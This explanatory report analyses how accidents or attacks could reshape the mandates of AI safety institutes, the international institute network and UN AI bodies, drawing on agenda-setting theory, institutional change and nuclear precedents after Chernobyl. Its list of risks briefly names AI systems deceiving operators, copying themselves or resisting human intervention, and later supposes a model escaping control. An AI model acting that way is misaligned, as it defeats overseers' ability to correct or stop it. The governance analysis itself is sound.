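# How crises change the mandates of AI safety institutes and international AI bodies

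## What the institutes and international bodies are, and what a mandate consists of

AI safety institutes are government bodies that study the most advanced AI systems, mainly by testing them, so that governments know what the systems can do and what harm they might cause. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and at least ten other governments have followed. There is also a European regulator, a network through which the institutes cooperate, and two United Nations bodies. All of these bodies are new, and few are based on a statute.

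A serious accident or attack involving AI would very probably lead governments to reconsider what these bodies are for. The institutes might gain staff, money and authority for work on the gravest dangers, but governments might also reassign their staff to whatever had just gone wrong. Most of the evidence on such changes comes from comparable crises in nuclear safety, public health, finance and emergency management. Only a few cases so far involve AI, chiefly the alarm in spring 2026 over Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic.

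### The bodies and what they may do

The British institute tests AI models before and after release and does research, but it cannot compel a company to share a model or delay its release. It opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. AISI stands for both names.

In the United States, NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, set up an AI Safety Institute at President Biden's direction. Its job was to support the duties that Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave to the Commerce Department, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, said at an event held by CSIS, a Washington think tank, that the institute would test new models by agreement with their developers, issue guidance and do research, and that it was "not a regulatory organization"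 (transcript in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024). The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026.

Japan opened its institute in February 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Innovation*. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups it with the British and American institutes. All three were technical bodies inside government with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI, and they did research, worked on standards and cooperated with counterparts abroad. Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea then set up institutes or gave an existing office the job. These bodies may test and advise but have no power to forbid anything. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International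 Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) adds the Chinese AI Safety Network to the organisations that may play a similar role. Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to found an institute, which *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes as having a "purely non-regulatory mandate".

The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* points out that the EU AI Office, unlike all of these, enforces binding law, the EU AI Act. The Office can demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission, of which it is a part, can fine them. It has no authority over military or national-security uses, because the Act excludes them.

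The International Network of AI Safety Institutes came out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where more than twenty countries affirmed the institutes' role, as Mohanty and Bharadwaj describe in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Technical staff from nine countries and the EU first met that November in San Francisco, and the European Office of Cyprus' *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* treats that meeting as the launch. Members may run joint tests and compare methods, but the network cannot give them orders. Its founding statement did not define specific goals or mechanisms, as CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) observes.

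The UN General Assembly created the two remaining bodies in August 2025. The forty experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarise the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities but may not prescribe policy. Member states meet yearly at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to compare approaches, and its conclusions do not bind them.

### The seven parts of a mandate

A mandate is what a government tells a public body to do, along with the means and limits it sets. It has seven parts: a legal basis, a list of tasks, a range of risks, powers, a reporting line, some degree of freedom to publish, and a budget with the staff it pays for. A government can change one part without changing the others, so describing an institute only as "strengthened" or "weakened" gives little information. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*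 (2023), AISI's founding text, contains or implies all seven. It turned the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the Prime Minister had announced that April, into a permanent institute.

That paper is AISI's only legal basis. The Secretary of State presented it to Parliament, but Parliament passed no Act, so a later minister can change the arrangement with another paper. A year later, Ilott and Leung, AISI's director and chief technology officer, reported in *Our First Year* that the government planned to give the institute a basis in statute, which they called critical to its power and independence. Two years after that, AISI still could not compel companies to share their models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) noted in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only legislation would change this. The American institute was based on an executive order, which is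 no more secure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, yet the institute survived, so a weak legal basis makes a body easier to change but does not determine how it will change.

AISI began with three tasks: evaluating advanced AI systems, conducting basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, academics and the public. The department described these as initial functions, which the institute would adjust within its broader mission. The institute can therefore change much of its work without new instructions, but not all of it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, for example, would like AISI to help build a British industry of private AI testers, and they accept that this would take "a conscious political decision to widen its mandate".

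For the range of risks, the paper gave four areas that early evaluations would probably cover:

- dual-use capabilities, meaning help that a model could give to someone planning a cyberattack, a chemical or biological weapon, or a disinformation campaign
- societal impacts such as discrimination, loss of privacy, manipulation and damage to democratic institutions
- the safety and security of the systems themselves, including how easily an attacker can break their safeguards
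- loss of control, including a system's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or resist human attempts to intervene

The department did not rank the four risks, and it expected the list to grow. The overall mission, to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity", would fit an institute that spent nearly all its time on any one of them, so redirection, a shift of effort from one risk to another, could happen without any change in wording. The American institute began with a similarly wide range. ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) lists national security, public safety and individual rights. In Germany, the range is the least settled part of the design. Pralle and colleagues write that the Security Council's decision seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, while outside proposals extend to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and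 to loss of control. The responsible ministry has promised a broader remit in a second phase.

Under the British paper, AISI would not regulate, certify any system as safe, or be responsible for decisions to release one. The government would only "seek" access to models from the companies, so AISI had no right of access to invoke when the White House asked the leading American developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, Cavanaugh and Camilleri report. Having no powers may also have an advantage. Interest groups in the German debate argued that developers will cooperate more openly with an institute that is clearly separate from the regulators.

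The institute reported to the Secretary of State for Science. Her department kept the Taskforce's other work, including finding uses for AI in the public sector, so the staff who promoted AI were separate from those who tested it, though both worked under the same minister.

The department wrote that AISI would share results "as appropriate" but did not specify who decides what is appropriate. AISI's freedom to publish depends on that decision. Some discretion is unavoidable, since a full account of how a model helps with a weapon would itself help someone build one. Ilott and Leung gave this reason when they explained that AISI could not release all its results. The same discretion would also allow a finding to be withheld merely because it embarrassed a minister or a company, and an outsider would have trouble telling which reason applied.

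The final parts of a mandate are budget and staff. The government promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, if AISI could show it still needed the money. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Staff are harder to replace than funding. An institute that takes on a new duty without hiring new specialists has to move some from existing work, which is probably the easiest way for priorities to change unnoticed.

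### New names and new superiors

A change of name does not by itself change any of the seven parts of a mandate. AISI's founding paper had already put both safety and security in scope before "Safety" became "Security" in its title. The research areas it listed in 2026 still included alignment (whether systems behave as their makers intend), human control over systems that do not behave as intended, and the ability of models to copy themselves. Bias and discrimination, prominent in 2023, were not among the examples. That is a change in the range of risks, and ministers could have made it under the old name. The American body's latest name uses a term that the whole federal government has adopted in place of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026), so it is poor evidence about the work of one office. A new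 name may still reflect a real change, but confirming that requires checking the tasks, powers and budget.

A change of reporting line can matter a great deal, even if it looks administrative, because the superior sets priorities, hears findings first and has other aims that the institute's work may help or hinder. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced in July 2026 that responsibility for AISI would move from the science department, which the Prime Minister was breaking up, to the Cabinet Office at the centre of government. The announcement gave the institute no new tasks or powers.

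Four months later, AISI's directors wrote to him to warn about the pace of AI development (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). He received the letter on 29 November and read from it the next day to the parliamentary committee that questions prime ministers. He read out the directors' belief, which they called highly uncertain, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

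The July move does not explain all of this. AISI's chief technology officer was already the Prime Minister's adviser on AI while the institute still belonged to the science department, so it already had a way to reach him. Being closer to the Prime Minister also has drawbacks. The letter became public because Burnham asked AISI to publish it, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), and a prime minister who found such a letter inconvenient could choose not to ask. The Cabinet Office is also now in charge of spreading AI through the civil service, and may not always welcome reasons to slow down.

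### Shocks and kinds of risk

A shock is a sudden, visible event that makes governments reconsider an existing arrangement. It may be a disaster, an attack or a demonstration of a dangerous capability. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Shocks also include demonstrations that frighten governments before harming anyone, but not harmful incidents that nobody in government notices.

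AI may cause three broad kinds of harm. The first is misuse, in which someone uses a system that works as designed to do harm, for instance to break into a hospital's computers or plan a chemical attack. The second is malfunction, in which the system does something that neither its makers nor its users wanted. Malfunctions range from a wrong diagnosis to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop the system. The third is wider social harm, such as discrimination, lost jobs or a public that no longer trusts what it reads. This can build up even when every system works and no user means harm.

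Catastrophic risk falls on both sides of this division because it is defined by scale. It is the risk of mass casualties or worse, and it includes both AI-aided weapons, which are a form of misuse, and loss of human control over AI systems. Most misuse is far less harmful. A shock can therefore move an institute toward "security" in the everyday sense and away from catastrophic risk at the same time, if specialists in biological weapons or loss of control have to work on ordinary computer crime instead.

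Burnham raised both future and present risks before the committee. He spoke about AI systems that might one day improve themselves without human involvement, and about a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he believed AI tools had assisted. The attack had already put services offline, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. He also told members that reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November had exceeded those of the previous six months combined.

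### Should catastrophic risk come first?

Many people think, with good arguments, that a government should start with the harms AI is causing now, through fabricated intimate images, biased decisions and chatbots that encourage dangerous acts. The victims can be counted, and a government answerable to them might well put them first. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), said that the government's responsibility "begins with protecting people from new social harms". He does not oppose work on the larger dangers, and he praised AISI in the same speech, but it is natural for an elected politician to begin with harms that voters can see.

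The evidence about the larger dangers is also thinner. The foreword to AISI's founding paper acknowledged that the existence of some risks was "contentious and polarising", and three years later the institute's directors still described their warning as highly uncertain. An institute known for careful measurement may lose some of its standing by warning of things it cannot yet measure. AI companies direct their own safety research mostly at models before release, according to ITU, and commercial pressures leave healthcare, finance and misinformation comparatively neglected. A public institute that concentrates on dangerous capabilities before release might also duplicate the companies' work and leave those areas neglected.

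Those who would put catastrophic risk first reply that other authorities can deal with much of the rest. Kelly pointed out that regulators already have powers over the use of AI in lending and hiring, while the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that only governments can run certain national-security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. Companies' own tests are no substitute, since outsiders cannot verify the results. Some harms would also leave no chance to learn from the mistake. AISI's directors wrote in November 2026 that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. On this view, that is a reason to do the research before such systems arrive.

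Much of the disagreement depends on who else would do the work that an institute sets aside. Where strong regulators already handle discrimination and consumer protection, an institute can leave those subjects out with little harm. A country whose only AI expertise is in one small office might sensibly choose a wider range of subjects. The Singaporean institute and the EU AI Office have to weigh safety against other aims such as innovation. A finding that an institute has shifted its focus toward or away from catastrophic risk describes where its people and money have gone. Whether the shift was good depends on the arguments above and on what the institute gave up to make it.

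## How an event becomes a new mandate

A disaster changes a mandate through a series of steps, and the process can stop at any of them. The event has to attract attention, people then argue about what it means, someone in government takes up a proposal, and officials either write new rules or apply the old ones differently. Political scientists have mostly studied these steps separately, with theories built for different purposes, but the theories fit together fairly well.

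The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows on a small scale how an event becomes a new mandate. WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study of past crises for the London think tank Chatham House, reports that it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It encrypted files at more than a third of the trusts that run hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and cost the service £92 million. The British government then centralised its response to cyber incidents and added cyber risks to the work of its central emergency unit. Attacks on hospitals drew much criticism abroad, but very little new international governance followed.

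### From event to attention

The political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that officials and the public learn about at the same time. The timing matters because an industry or ministry that hears first can prepare its own account of what happened. Some AI shocks would not meet the timing condition, because a developer that discovers a dangerous capability in testing may know about it for weeks before anyone outside does.

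Birkland, in *After Disaster*, compared what followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. The amount of damage explained less of the political response than whether organised people had something to propose. Seismologists and engineers had long campaigned for safer building, and they used the attention Congress gave each earthquake. Hurricanes did comparable damage, but few people campaigned in this way for protection against them, so Congress talked mainly about relief. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a deadlock over liability that had lasted more than a decade, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power were so entrenched by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 that each side took it as confirmation of what it already believed. Birkland and Schwaeble (2019),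 in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, stress that focusing events work differently at different times and in different fields.

Cybersecurity is a much older and larger profession than research on loss of control. By Birkland's reasoning, more people would be ready to push for policy change after an AI-assisted cyberattack than after a model briefly escaped its operators' control, even if the escape pointed to the greater danger.

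In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained why attention can greatly change policy after years of little change. A legislature can deal with only a few subjects at once, so it leaves the rest to small groups of specialists, who keep policy stable as long as outsiders think well of their subject. When the subject's reputation worsens, other committees, courts and local governments claim a say, and each new critic encourages the next. Policy then changes abruptly, until a new group of specialists takes over and stabilizes it. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. With colleagues, they later found it in US federal spending. Most budget items changed very little from year to year and a few changed enormously, with fewer moderate changes than in a bell curve.

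The decline of nuclear power in the United States shows how an event can get too much credit for a change. Before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, press coverage had already turned critical and American utilities had all but stopped ordering reactors. The accident sped up the decline, but anyone who looked only at the years after 1979 would blame it for the whole decline. It is easy to make the same mistake about an AI institute whose priorities shift soon after an incident.

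### The contest over what happened

Even when an event gets wide attention, people can disagree about what it shows. Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell studied these disagreements in *Crisis Exploitation* (2009), which draws on fifteen cases. They define crisis exploitation as the deliberate use of talk about crisis to raise or lower support for officeholders and policies. Some participants deny that anything exceptional has happened. Others call the event a threat to arrangements that deserve defending, while critics present it as proof that those arrangements have failed. The participants argue over both blame and policy, and a government can win one argument and lose the other. Leaders sometimes fall, sometimes escape unharmed and sometimes come out stronger. Boin and his colleagues suggested that much depends on whether people see the cause as outside the government's control,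 how long the leader has held office, and who runs the inquiry. Fifteen cases are too few to establish how much each factor matters.

WannaCry could be explained in several ways. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many organisations, including the NHS, had not installed it. British political leaders stressed that the attack was global and had no specific target. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote on the company's blog that governments were partly to blame because they stockpiled software flaws, including the one the attackers had used. Some NHS trusts had shut down their own systems because central advice came too late, and Britain's centralising reforms addressed this last problem.

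An AI-assisted attack on hospitals would be even more open to interpretation. If ministers blamed poorly maintained hospital systems, money would probably go to the cybersecurity agency. If they blamed the developer's safeguards, the institute that tests models would have a case for more staff and perhaps for a legal right of access to models. They might also see the attack as a preview of what a more capable model could do, which would strengthen the case for work on catastrophic risk.

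Boin and 't Hart returned to the subject after COVID-19 in *From Crisis to Reform?* (2022). They concluded from earlier research that people should not be too optimistic about crises bringing reform, and that the chances of reform depend partly on whose interpretation of the crisis prevails.

### Proposals that already exist

A minister who wants to act within weeks has to choose from proposals that already exist. John Kingdon built his theory of policymaking around this fact in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three streams that run largely independently: problems that people want solved, proposals that specialists draft and revise, and politics, meaning elections, changes of government and the public mood. A policy window opens when the three come together, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as an often fleeting opportunity. Advocates whom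 Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs wait for such moments with a proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem has just become urgent. A government may therefore respond to a disaster with a policy that has little to do with what caused the disaster.

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that preparation matters because attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch. They write that many windows of opportunity open, but most close before anyone has used them. Even a widely discussed proposal may fail, because a government must still select it over competing alternatives and formally make it policy, which is how Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines adoption.

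Kingdon's evidence came from 247 interviews conducted between 1976 and 1979, according to SuperSummary's study guide to his book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Most were with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. His account may not hold equally well for a British ministry or a UN assembly, where fewer outsiders can press a proposal. It does fit one international example well, the amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. American officials had led the drafting years before governments were willing to agree to it, as Wilkinson and colleagues recount. Because the draft existed, governments could act relatively quickly at Kigali in 2016, after a change in politics rather than a disaster.

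Kingdon also found that proposals survive among specialists if they are technically workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who will decide. These conditions favour modest changes. Moving ten of an AI institute's testers to cybersecurity meets all three, whereas a licensing system for advanced models would need legislation, new staff and a government willing to confront the industry. The British plan to put AISI on a statutory basis, which its leaders described in 2024, falls in between. It has been available for two years, so an incident could lead Parliament to pass it.

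### How often disasters change nothing

Famous reforms make disasters seem more likely to lead to reform than they are, because hardly anyone writes about the disasters that didn't. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, avoided this problem by studying 85 countries regardless of what their governments had done. For each country, they compared the natural hazards of 2007–2011 with its long-term average, counting events, deaths, people affected and economic losses. They then checked whether its policies for reducing disaster risk improved between that period and 2011–2015, using governments' ratings of their own progress, from 1 to 5, on 22 activities under a UN framework.

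Countries with unusually frequent or severe disasters did not improve their policies more than other countries did. The correlations were very weak and slightly negative, whether the long-term average covered ten, twenty, thirty or forty years. Of the 85 governments, 63 reported improving their policies, but something other than disasters seems to have driven the improvement.

Japan and Chile show that similar cases can have very different outcomes. Both are rich and suffered economic losses well above their thirty-year averages, 3.4 times as high in Japan and about 5.5 times in Chile. Chile's policy score rose by 0.85, the second-largest rise of all, while Japan's did not change, although its losses included those from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami that caused the Fukushima nuclear disaster.

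These scores may miss a lot. Governments graded themselves, and the scores cover general disaster policy at national level, so a country could overhaul its nuclear regulator and still show no change. Natural hazards are also familiar, so most governments learn little from a flood. An AI incident might reveal a danger that ministers had dismissed, and so could lead to more policy change. The result is still strong evidence against the assumption that a bad enough event will force governments to act.

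Nohrstedt and colleagues review several possible reasons. Recovery uses up money and staff that prevention would need, though their data could not confirm that this was the cause. Leaders may prefer to restore order and defend the policies they have. Where a field is already polarised, rival groups interpret the event to suit themselves, as happened with nuclear power. The opposite danger is that pressure to "do something" can lead to hasty and disproportionate measures. A small AI institute could quickly run short of staff for prevention if its few specialists had to spend months investigating one incident.

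### Four ways in which rules change

When a government does act, it has several ways to change what a body does. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, distinguish four:

- Displacement is the removal of old rules and their replacement with new ones. It can be sudden, as in a revolution, or slow, as when market institutions in China gradually took over from state-controlled ones.
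- Layering is the addition of new rules on top of old ones that remain in force. European conservatives could not dismantle public pensions, but they managed to add voluntary private ones beside them.
- Drift occurs when rules stay the same while the world changes, so that their effect changes. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party kept its majorities partly by leaving electoral districts alone while voters moved to the cities.
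- Conversion is the use of existing rules for a new purpose. The YMCA changed over many years from a mainly religious organisation into a community one.

Which of these is likely depends on whether the existing arrangement has defenders who can block change (strong veto players) and on how much room the rules leave for interpretation.

| | Rules leave little room for interpretation | Rules leave much room for interpretation |
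|---|---|---|
| Strong veto players | Layering | Drift |
| Weak veto players | Displacement | Conversion |

Strong veto players can prevent others from abolishing a rule or openly applying it in a new way, which rules out displacement and makes conversion difficult. They are less able to stop someone from adding another rule beside it. A veto alone also cannot keep an old rule effective when circumstances change, because updating the rule takes active support. Where veto players are weak, reformers can take the easier route of keeping a vague rule's text and changing how it is applied, but they have to replace a precise rule.

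The boundary between drift and conversion is not always clear. Mahoney and Thelen also use "drift" to describe the large differences in how vigorously American presidents have enforced workplace-safety law. Strictly, though, a president who decides to enforce a law less has changed how officials apply it, which is nearer to conversion. For an AI institute, the difference affects the remedy. An institute drifts if nobody updates its tests while models improve, and more money may fix this. But if a minister tells the staff to stop testing for something, only another decision will reverse it.

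The theory is also limited here because Mahoney and Thelen developed it to explain gradual change without shocks. A crisis may weaken veto players, moving a body from the upper row of the table to the lower one until those players recover.

### An institute set up by ministers and a body set up by treaty

A voluntary institute founded by executive decision belongs in the lower right of the table. Ministers can change its work without the agreement of anyone outside government, and its mission is usually broad, as AISI's is. The expected form of change after a shock is therefore conversion, which is quick and easy.

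This prediction is about how mandates change, not in which direction. If terrorists used a model to help make a biological weapon, the same flexibility would let a minister move staff to work on catastrophic risk within days, and move them away just as easily after the next shock. The prediction would be wrong if governments usually responded to incidents by giving such institutes detailed statutes or by abolishing them.

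A developer has no vote on an institute's mandate, but it can block work that depends on its models by refusing access to them. A foreign government can ask it to refuse, as the White House did in September 2026. Veto players may therefore have little power over an institute's priorities but a lot over a particular test. Conversion toward tasks that developers welcome, such as finding flaws in other firms' software, should be easier than conversion toward tests that might delay a product.

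Some bodies have used vague rules to grow stronger without new powers from the legislature. In 1964 the US Congress deliberately weakened the law creating the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission so that it would pass. Officials and civil-rights groups then brought cases to court, and judges interpreted the law so broadly that it became the basis of one of the world's strongest systems of affirmative action. AISI would struggle to copy this because it has no statute for a court to interpret. Any broad reading of its mandate has to come from ministers.

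A treaty body normally has strong veto players, since a state can refuse to accept new obligations and an amendment may wait years for enough ratifications. If the treaty sets out precise duties, change is likely to come through layering, in which states leave the old text alone and negotiate an additional agreement. If the text is vague, drift is more likely. Even a precise rule can drift when the technology moves. For example, a treaty might require inspections of every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. As developers learned to get the same abilities from less computing power, a growing number of dangerous models would fall below the limit, although no state had voted to weaken the treaty.

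The two UN bodies on AI do not quite fit either description. The General Assembly created them by resolution, so changing their terms would not require ratification. But states that object to a stronger mandate can bargain for weaker wording or ignore what the bodies produce.

### Whether international bodies expand their own tasks

So far governments have made all the changes to mandates. Barnett and Finnemore (1999), in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, argued that the staff of international organisations make some of these changes themselves. Earlier theories mostly explained why states create such organisations rather than how the organisations behave afterwards. Barnett and Finnemore drew on the sociologist Max Weber, who held that bureaucracies have authority of their own because people accept impersonal rules and expert knowledge as legitimate.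 An organisation with this authority can define a problem, decide which cases count as examples of it and recommend a remedy, which often includes more work for the organisation.

In *Rules for the World* (2004), Barnett and Finnemore reject the view that international organizations are little more than instruments of states. One of their main examples is the International Monetary Fund, which states founded to help members with temporary shortages of foreign currency. The Fund's economists came to believe that these shortages had causes in domestic policy, so its advice and loan conditions expanded to cover taxes, budgets and much else. When a programme failed, the staff could conclude that they had intervened too narrowly. Such expansion is not necessarily an improvement, and Barnett and Finnemore also warn that bureaucracies can become obsessed with their own rules.

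*Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), edited by Darren Hawkins, David Lake, Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney, treats states as principals and international organisations as their agents. It describes how states keep control by writing the mandate, choosing the leaders, setting the budget and demanding reports. They can also take a task away. An organisation that appears to expand by itself may therefore be doing what its most powerful members want. It may also stop just short of anything they would punish, so that they never have to use their powers.

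Much of the evidence fits both accounts. If a body takes on a new task and no state objects, its staff may have acted independently, or they may have judged correctly what states would accept. An expansion that a powerful member openly opposed but failed to reverse would be better evidence for Barnett and Finnemore's account. Staff have more room to act when states disagree, because members who can veto a new task can also veto the withdrawal of one that staff have already taken up.

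The UN's scientific panel on AI has some of the authority that Barnett and Finnemore describe, since it speaks as a group of experts. It could give catastrophic risk more weight by devoting more of its reports to the subject. It could not start inspecting companies unless states gave it the power to do so.

### Four factors and three cases

Wilkinson and colleagues try to say when a crisis leads to lasting international governance. They name four factors:

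- Framing affects whether people see an incident as an isolated failure or as a shared threat that justifies an exceptional response.
- Legitimate authority allows a few officials or experts to decide quickly without the usual vetoes. If others contest that authority, the response stalls.
- Existing pathways, such as legal mandates, international forums and emergency procedures, turn decisions into action. Crises speed up their use but seldom create them.
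- Aligned incentives keep a reform in place once attention has faded.

The first three factors closely match the steps described above: the contest over meaning, the weakening of veto players and the need for something ready to use. The fourth adds what happens later, when the people who lost the argument try again. In the WannaCry attack, the factors were present in Britain but missing internationally. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new, but its technical reputation was good enough for it to coordinate the response. No international institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

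The paper supports the four factors with three cases: the financial crisis of 2007–08, WannaCry and COVID-19. It selects them for their different levels of global impact, for how far outcomes depended on one another, and for "diversity in responses", with one interventionist, one networked and one improvised. Choosing cases partly by the response is a reasonable way to show that crises can take different courses. It cannot show how often they end in failure, because the proportion of failures among the three reflects the choice of cases. The paper acknowledges that not every crisis changes governance, and it discusses climate change as another failure. But its statement that crises "frequently produce governance of some kind" needs evidence like that of Nohrstedt and colleagues, who selected countries without regard to the outcome and whose results are much less encouraging.

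Three cases are also too few to separate the effects of four factors, which can combine in sixteen ways if each is either present or absent. The authors say the response to the financial crisis succeeded because several favourable conditions were present together, and that these were absent during COVID-19. This contrast does not show which condition mattered or whether one would have been enough, so it gives little support to their claim that strengthening any one of the four factors will help. The reasoning may also be circular, since an authority looks more legitimate in hindsight if its decisions worked.

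A somewhat different list later in the same chapter gives four characteristics of events likely to produce lasting solutions: an undeniable problem, harm that affects all major powers equally, a field in which experts already have standing, and existing ways to coordinate. Equal harm is a much stricter requirement than aligned incentives. An incident in which an American model disabled hospitals in Europe would fail to meet it, as would almost any attack that one state blamed on another.

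Wilkinson and colleagues count a crisis as a success if it produces durable governance, and they deliberately take no position on what good governance contains. By that standard, WannaCry was a domestic success, and it strengthened the response to ordinary computer crime. An AI incident could also meet all four conditions and still draw an institute's staff away from catastrophic risk.

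## Adding duties by treaty: nuclear bodies after Chernobyl, Iraq and Fukushima

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It began work in 1957. A 35-state Board of Governors directs it between the yearly General Conferences of all members, and a Director General runs its staff. Because the IAEA cannot impose a treaty on states, Mahoney and Thelen's theory predicts layering after a shock, and that is mostly what happened.

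In *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), Fischer observed that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the agency at a distance while all was well and accepted a larger role for it "when matters went badly". He had helped negotiate the agency's founding statute and then worked there for more than twenty years. The pattern he described fits Chernobyl and Iraq better than it fits Fukushima.

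| Shock | What states agreed | Time after the shock | Legally binding on states that join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Conventions on early notification and on assistance | 5 months | Yes |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety | 8 years | Yes, but enforced only by peer review |
| Iraq's weapons programme, found in 1991 | Model Additional Protocol | 6 years | Yes |
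| Fukushima, March 2011 | Action Plan on Nuclear Safety | 6 months | No |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | Vienna Declaration | Almost 4 years | No |

### Chernobyl: a duty to warn

Before 1986 the IAEA could only advise on the safety of power plants. In 1974 it began writing codes and guides on siting, designing and running reactors, which its Board decided would be recommendations. From 1982 it also offered to send expert teams to review how a plant was run, if the government invited them. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, Director General Sigvard Eklund proposed two binding conventions, one on reporting accidents promptly and one on helping countries that suffered them. The Board turned him down because it thought guidelines would be enough.

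Groups of experts met in 1982, 1983 and 1984, and the IAEA published their work as *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) and *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). These guidelines made it possible to reach agreement quickly in 1986. The Nordic countries had already signed an agreement on emergency assistance in 1963, and the IAEA had sent its members model agreements of the same kind in 1967 (IAEA Bulletin, 1986).

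On 26 April 1986 an explosion destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and the rest of the world did not know for two days. On 21 May the IAEA's Board asked for experts to draft two agreements based on the two sets of guidelines. Experts from 62 states met on 21 July and finished on 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), which contains both drafts and a record of the final session. The General Conference adopted the texts at a special session in September and opened them for signature on 26 September, exactly five months after the accident. Fischer called this a speed record for agreements between governments.

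The drafters kept much of the guidelines. Under the 1985 guidelines, an event was reportable if radioactive material had crossed or might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". Article 1 of the notification convention has almost the same test. Both texts list much the same information for a state to send: the time and nature of the accident, how it may develop, the characteristics of the release, weather conditions, monitoring results and protective measures. Both also call for contact points that are available around the clock. The assistance convention kept the division of command from the 1984 guidelines, in which the country that asks for help directs the whole operation and the helpers name someone to supervise their own people.

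The main change was that notification became compulsory. The guidelines were voluntary and meant for neighbouring states that wished to make arrangements with each other. A party to the notification convention must tell the states that may be physically affected "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA. The IAEA must pass the warning on, keep the list of contacts and, if asked, coordinate help. The convention did not give the IAEA the right to visit the site or to issue a warning that the government concerned had withheld.

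Most of the argument was about which accidents to cover. The United States refused to include accidents involving nuclear weapons, on national security grounds, while many other states wanted every release covered, whatever its source. The compromise was Article 3, under which states "may" report other accidents. Four nuclear powers, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China, then indicated that they would do so. Italy objected that the state with the most reason to stay silent would decide whether it had to report, because the duty applied only if that state's government judged both that a release might cross its border and that the release could matter for safety on the other side. Italy proposed a duty to report any significant release, even one that stayed within the country, but did not persuade the other states.

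*Nuclear Power Safety* (1988), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, pointed out that neither convention made accidents less likely. The IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986), prepared for the same special session, reaffirmed that each country was responsible for the safety of its own plants.

A treaty on safety itself took much longer. Drafting began in 1992, states completed the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, and it entered into force on 24 October 1996, according to the IAEA's *Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety to Start Diplomatic Conference* (2015). The drafters left out any reference to the IAEA's safety codes because they feared a treaty would lock in standards that would need frequent revision. The convention relies on peer review instead. Each country reports on its own plants, and the other parties read the reports and question them at regular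 meetings, but no one can fine a country or close a reactor based on the findings.

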